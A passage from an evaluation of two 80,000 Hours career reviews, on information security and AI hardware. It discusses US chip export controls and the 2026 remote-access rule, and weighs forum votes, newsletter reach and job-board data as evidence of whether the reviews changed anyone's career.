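Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have more access to American chips than the export rules suggest. Smugglers take chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented the same restricted chips in data centres abroad. They also copy American models through distillation, so they need less compute than the original developers did. Compute may therefore matter as much as before for whoever builds the best model first, but be less of an obstacle for whoever follows. If so, restricting chips still slows a rival down, but by less than the 2023 argument implied.

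The amount of hardware involved has grown. In 2023 Grunewald was writing about training runs that used thousands of chips. The US has since approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee report described in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, and Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official who worked on China policy, told 80,000 Hours that Beijing has so far rationed Nvidia chips. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

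More efficient algorithms haven't made compute unimportant either. They reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but a leading company can use the compute it saves to build a stronger model. In a footnote, Grunewald also speculated that AI systems might one day do AI research, in which case more compute would produce ideas faster. Three years in, the forecast is holding up well, and this now looks like one of the best points in the review. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work, and running those systems takes chips.

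### Have governments started to hire hardware experts?

Grunewald was less sure about government jobs. In 2023 it wasn't clear that governments wanted to hire hardware experts directly, but they might come to see the knowledge as extremely valuable, and then demand would be high.

US politicians are now interested in the issue. 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to close the loophole that let companies use restricted chips remotely through cloud services. A House vote doesn't make law by itself, but in November the executive branch issued a rule on the same problem. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop people getting round export restrictions through data centres in other countries.

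Hardware experts can help with the technical details of that rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

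The threshold also applies across linked data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. An operator therefore can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster into several small ones on paper. But a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. How much that would help depends on how well people can train a model across distant sites with slow connections. This is much the same question as with the A800, and the answer will change as training methods improve. The law firm Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as important subjects for industry comment.

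It is harder to show that all this has created jobs. In "Technical governance", 80,000 Hours expects "many new hardware-focused regulatory roles in the next few years" and names BIS as a key employer. That is more confident than the 2023 review, but it is still a forecast. BIS might not be the right place to look for these jobs, since it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule. Another reason for caution is that CAISI, the agency that 80,000 Hours considers the likely home of US AI regulation, has a budget of about $15 million a year.

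If the jobs come, many may not require years at a chip company. 80,000 Hours now says government advisers need less technical expertise than many people imagine, and officials in Washington often value an ordinary computer science degree. For many roles, it puts more weight on the ability to explain a compute threshold to a senator's staff than on being at the research frontier. Designing verification equipment still takes deep hardware experience, but a graduate who wants a policy job might do better to apply for a fellowship now than to spend five years at Nvidia first.

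## How much attention did the reviews receive, and did they change careers?

There is little public evidence of how people responded to the two reviews, and nearly all of it is about the security one. 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have published readership figures for either, so any estimate of their effect has to rely on forum votes, site-wide statistics and a few personal accounts.

### Votes and comments on the EA Forum

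The EA Forum copy of the information security review has a score of 56. A post's score is the votes for it minus the votes against, with more weight given to votes from users whose posts and comments have scored well, so a few dozen voters or fewer can produce a 56. The score shows roughly how much active forum users liked the post. It is a poor guide to how many people read the review, because most readers don't vote and it doesn't count people who read the original on 80,000 Hours' site.

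In *EA Public Interest Tech*, the forum user Eevee (2022) collected the security review and nine other posts about using technical skills to do good. Six of those nine have higher scores than the review, including the three shown here with it.

| Forum post | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post on security careers | 187 | 35 |
| Ladish and Lennart Heim's 2022 post on information security and AI | 134 | 8 |
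| 80,000 Hours' software engineering review | 93 | 19 |
| Bloomfield's security review | 56 | 10 |

The fairest comparison is with the software engineering review, because it is also a copy of an 80,000 Hours career review. The security review got about 60 per cent of the software engineering review's score and half as many comments. The two older security posts did far better than either review, so forum users probably didn't care less about security. By January 2023, people who followed the subject had already had two chances to vote for much the same argument.

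The ten comments came from a handful of people, including Bloomfield and the review's editor. Four were about whether organisations could rely on contractors. Most of the rest involved a commenter with more than six years in security, who wanted organisations with strong AI capabilities to use networks with no connection to the outside world. The commenter admitted that nobody would take the idea seriously yet. Another commenter replied that specialists in industrial control systems advise against such networks because staff who need to move data carry it across on infected USB drives, and that the problem would be worse in AI research, which needs so much outside data. The first commenter had used a working isolated network in the Israeli military, where computers blocked USB drives and people had to transfer data through a set procedure. They added that defenders only need to make an attack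 very costly. RAND's highest security level later included such a network, though only for storing weights.

The same commenter worried that Bloomfield's section on entering with a degree might nudge people towards getting one. The editor answered that whether to get one depends on the person and that many security professionals have no degree. The commenter also warned against spending years practising attacks to prepare for defensive work. Nobody in the thread said the review had changed their plans.

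The hardware review doesn't seem to have been posted or discussed on the EA Forum. The graduate student's long post about AI hardware responded to the 2020 list of career ideas, so it isn't evidence of interest in the later article. IAPS announced the review in a short notice, but it employs the review's author. A more independent sign of interest is that Fellows, in *AI Safety and Governance*, a volunteer-written guide for engineers, puts the hardware profile first in a list of three resources.

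### How many people could have seen them?

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours told its newsletter subscribers that information security was now a priority path. 80,000 Hours reports that the newsletter had 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 and 428,532 a year later. If the list grew steadily, the announcement went to a little over 300,000 people. The web version mentions "over 500,000 newsletter subscribers", but that figure is from a standard sign-up box, also found on *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), and is not the size of the list in April 2023.

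The number of subscribers who opened the announcement is unknown. Some had probably signed up mainly for the free book that came with a subscription, and others had come through advertising. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, then cut back because its analysis suggested that the adverts weren't attracting especially promising users cheaply enough. The size of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many subscribers might seriously consider a technical career. 80,000 Hours' archive on AI hardware doesn't list a similar announcement for the hardware review.

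The site's main menu has linked to both reviews, so a visitor to any page could notice them. But the site's 6.6 million visits in 2024 added up to only 157,000 hours of reading, or about a minute and a half per visit. That average covers visits of very different lengths, but the narrated version of Bloomfield's review takes 20 minutes to listen to, so very few visits can have involved reading an article of that length in full. The narration came out on 4 June 2023, and its podcast listing shows no play count.

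### What people did with the idea

One person who went into security wrote on the EA Forum that they had been happy to learn that people who want to do good now considered it a promising career. They quickly found a junior job at a large consulting company. After a year and five projects, they thought most of the work did not improve the clients' security. In a typical project, a consultant would ask whether the client had installed a certain program, hear that it was too expensive, and write a report calling the system highly insecure without it. On other projects, the consultants gave clients subjective grades from 1 to 5 and then used the grades in elaborate calculations.

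The consultant felt they had learned more by studying alone. They advised others to skip consulting and start hacking by securing a home network, entering capture the flag contests and learning basic cryptography.

The post doesn't mention Bloomfield's review and may predate it. Its author knew of only one high-impact security job, at Anthropic, which would fit 2022, when Anthropic's security team was two part-timers. Bloomfield had suggested consultancies, among other specialist firms, as good places to learn in the first few years. The consultant's experience was the opposite, and two people who replied had also heard or seen bad things about security consultants. The consultant admitted that five projects at one company are a small sample, but a beginner choosing a consultancy on Bloomfield's advice would have good reason to ask what its projects achieve. The post's advice on self-study,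 however, is close to what Bloomfield suggested for trying the field out.

A mentor who advises effective altruists on IT careers, mostly at conferences, had regularly encouraged people in IT to stay there rather than retrain as machine-learning researchers. When people began asking how to retrain in security, the mentor again argued for staying in IT. The mentor's reason was that an organisation with a general IT team and one security specialist is probably more secure than one with a security team and no other technical staff. The mentor attributed the new interest to effective altruism's growing attention to security and AI risk, but did not name the review.

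Jeffrey Ladish described a similar trend in February 2024, saying in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that "a lot more people" were coming to him and to 80,000 Hours with a real interest in the problem. This is the best evidence that interest in security had risen within about a year of the review. Ladish had contributed to the review, so he had good reason to mention it if he thought it had caused the increase. Instead, he talked about RAND's research, a gathering of about 100 people at the hacker convention DEF CON, and a reading group that Anthropic's head of security ran to train security engineers.

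### Evidence of changed careers

80,000 Hours has fairly good evidence that it influences careers. In the 2024 EA Survey, 34 per cent of respondents named it when asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, more than named any other factor except personal connections. The survey reaches people already involved in effective altruism, so it can't show how the organisation affects other visitors to its site. 80,000 Hours also says, in a job advert for a lawyer, that thousands of people have changed careers because of its work. These claims cover the whole organisation, including its podcast and advising, rather than single articles.

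The effects of the job board and advising service are easier to trace. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who in 2024 took up an opportunity they had found on its job board, including volunteer positions and grants. It expects the true number to be higher, perhaps as much as three times higher. It later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Its advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, which people rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many of those placements or calls concerned security or hardware.

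Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed listings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. 80,000 Hours had marked 683 of them, or 18.7 per cent, as needing information security skills. At six leading AI companies the share was 48.7 per cent, higher than the share for software engineering or research. The board has no label for hardware skills, so there is no comparable figure for the AI hardware review.

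These numbers support the claim that AI companies want security people, but they don't measure how many of the jobs were filled or how many of the people hired had read the review. They also depend on what 80,000 Hours chooses to list. It posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, and acknowledged that it had got better at finding them. It also noticed that its listings for policy skills rose at about the time it moved AI policy to the top of its career rankings. Its staff could similarly have looked for more security jobs after it made security a priority path.

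More than three years after Bloomfield's review, Zurek concluded that career advice and training programmes in AI safety don't usually emphasise information security, and that they should mention it more. If Zurek is right, other advisers had been slow to follow 80,000 Hours, which had put information security near the top of its own recommendations.

No named person seems to have publicly credited either review with changing their career. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours added several stories of changed plans to its site, including those of the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, but its list of the stories doesn't link any of them to either review.

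### Other reasons people entered these fields

AI-related security and hardware work have both grown since the reviews came out, but many other things were pushing people in the same direction. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks before the security review appeared, and it made far more people think about AI. A student who became interested in protecting AI models in 2023 might have got the idea from the news, a friend or the forum posts that came before the review.

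They might also have got it from the 80,000 Hours podcast. Its interview with Nova DasSarma came out before the security review, and its interview with Lennart Heim on compute governance came out three months before the hardware review. People spent about 306,000 hours on the organisation's podcasts in 2023, twice as long as they spent reading its website, so an interview was probably many people's first introduction to either subject.

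Funding and training also came from other sources. Chaver invited people moving into AI security to apply for career-transition funding, and said that Coefficient Giving was interested in funding projects to train security engineers in AI risk. The 2026 security review points readers to a week-long bootcamp and several research fellowships. It opens with the security risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, which received more news coverage than any career review could. Someone hired in 2026 may have encountered several of these influences and might not be able to say which mattered.

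80,000 Hours made information security a priority path partly because AI labs had said they were struggling to fill security jobs. The labs would presumably have kept hiring without the review, so their hiring isn't necessarily evidence of its influence.

80,000 Hours tries to isolate its own influence in its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of candidates. In the first half of 2025, it counted 15 hires of people who hadn't applied by another route and whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering. An article's influence is much harder to isolate, because a reader might see the review in 2023, study for two years, join a fellowship and start work in 2026 without ever contacting 80,000 Hours. To identify such readers, somebody would have to ask new recruits what they had read and what they would have done otherwise.

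The lack of known career changes is weaker evidence against the hardware review than it may seem. By Grunewald's estimate, compute governance was so small in mid-2023 that two or three readers joining would have made the field noticeably larger, and they could easily have joined without writing a forum post about it.
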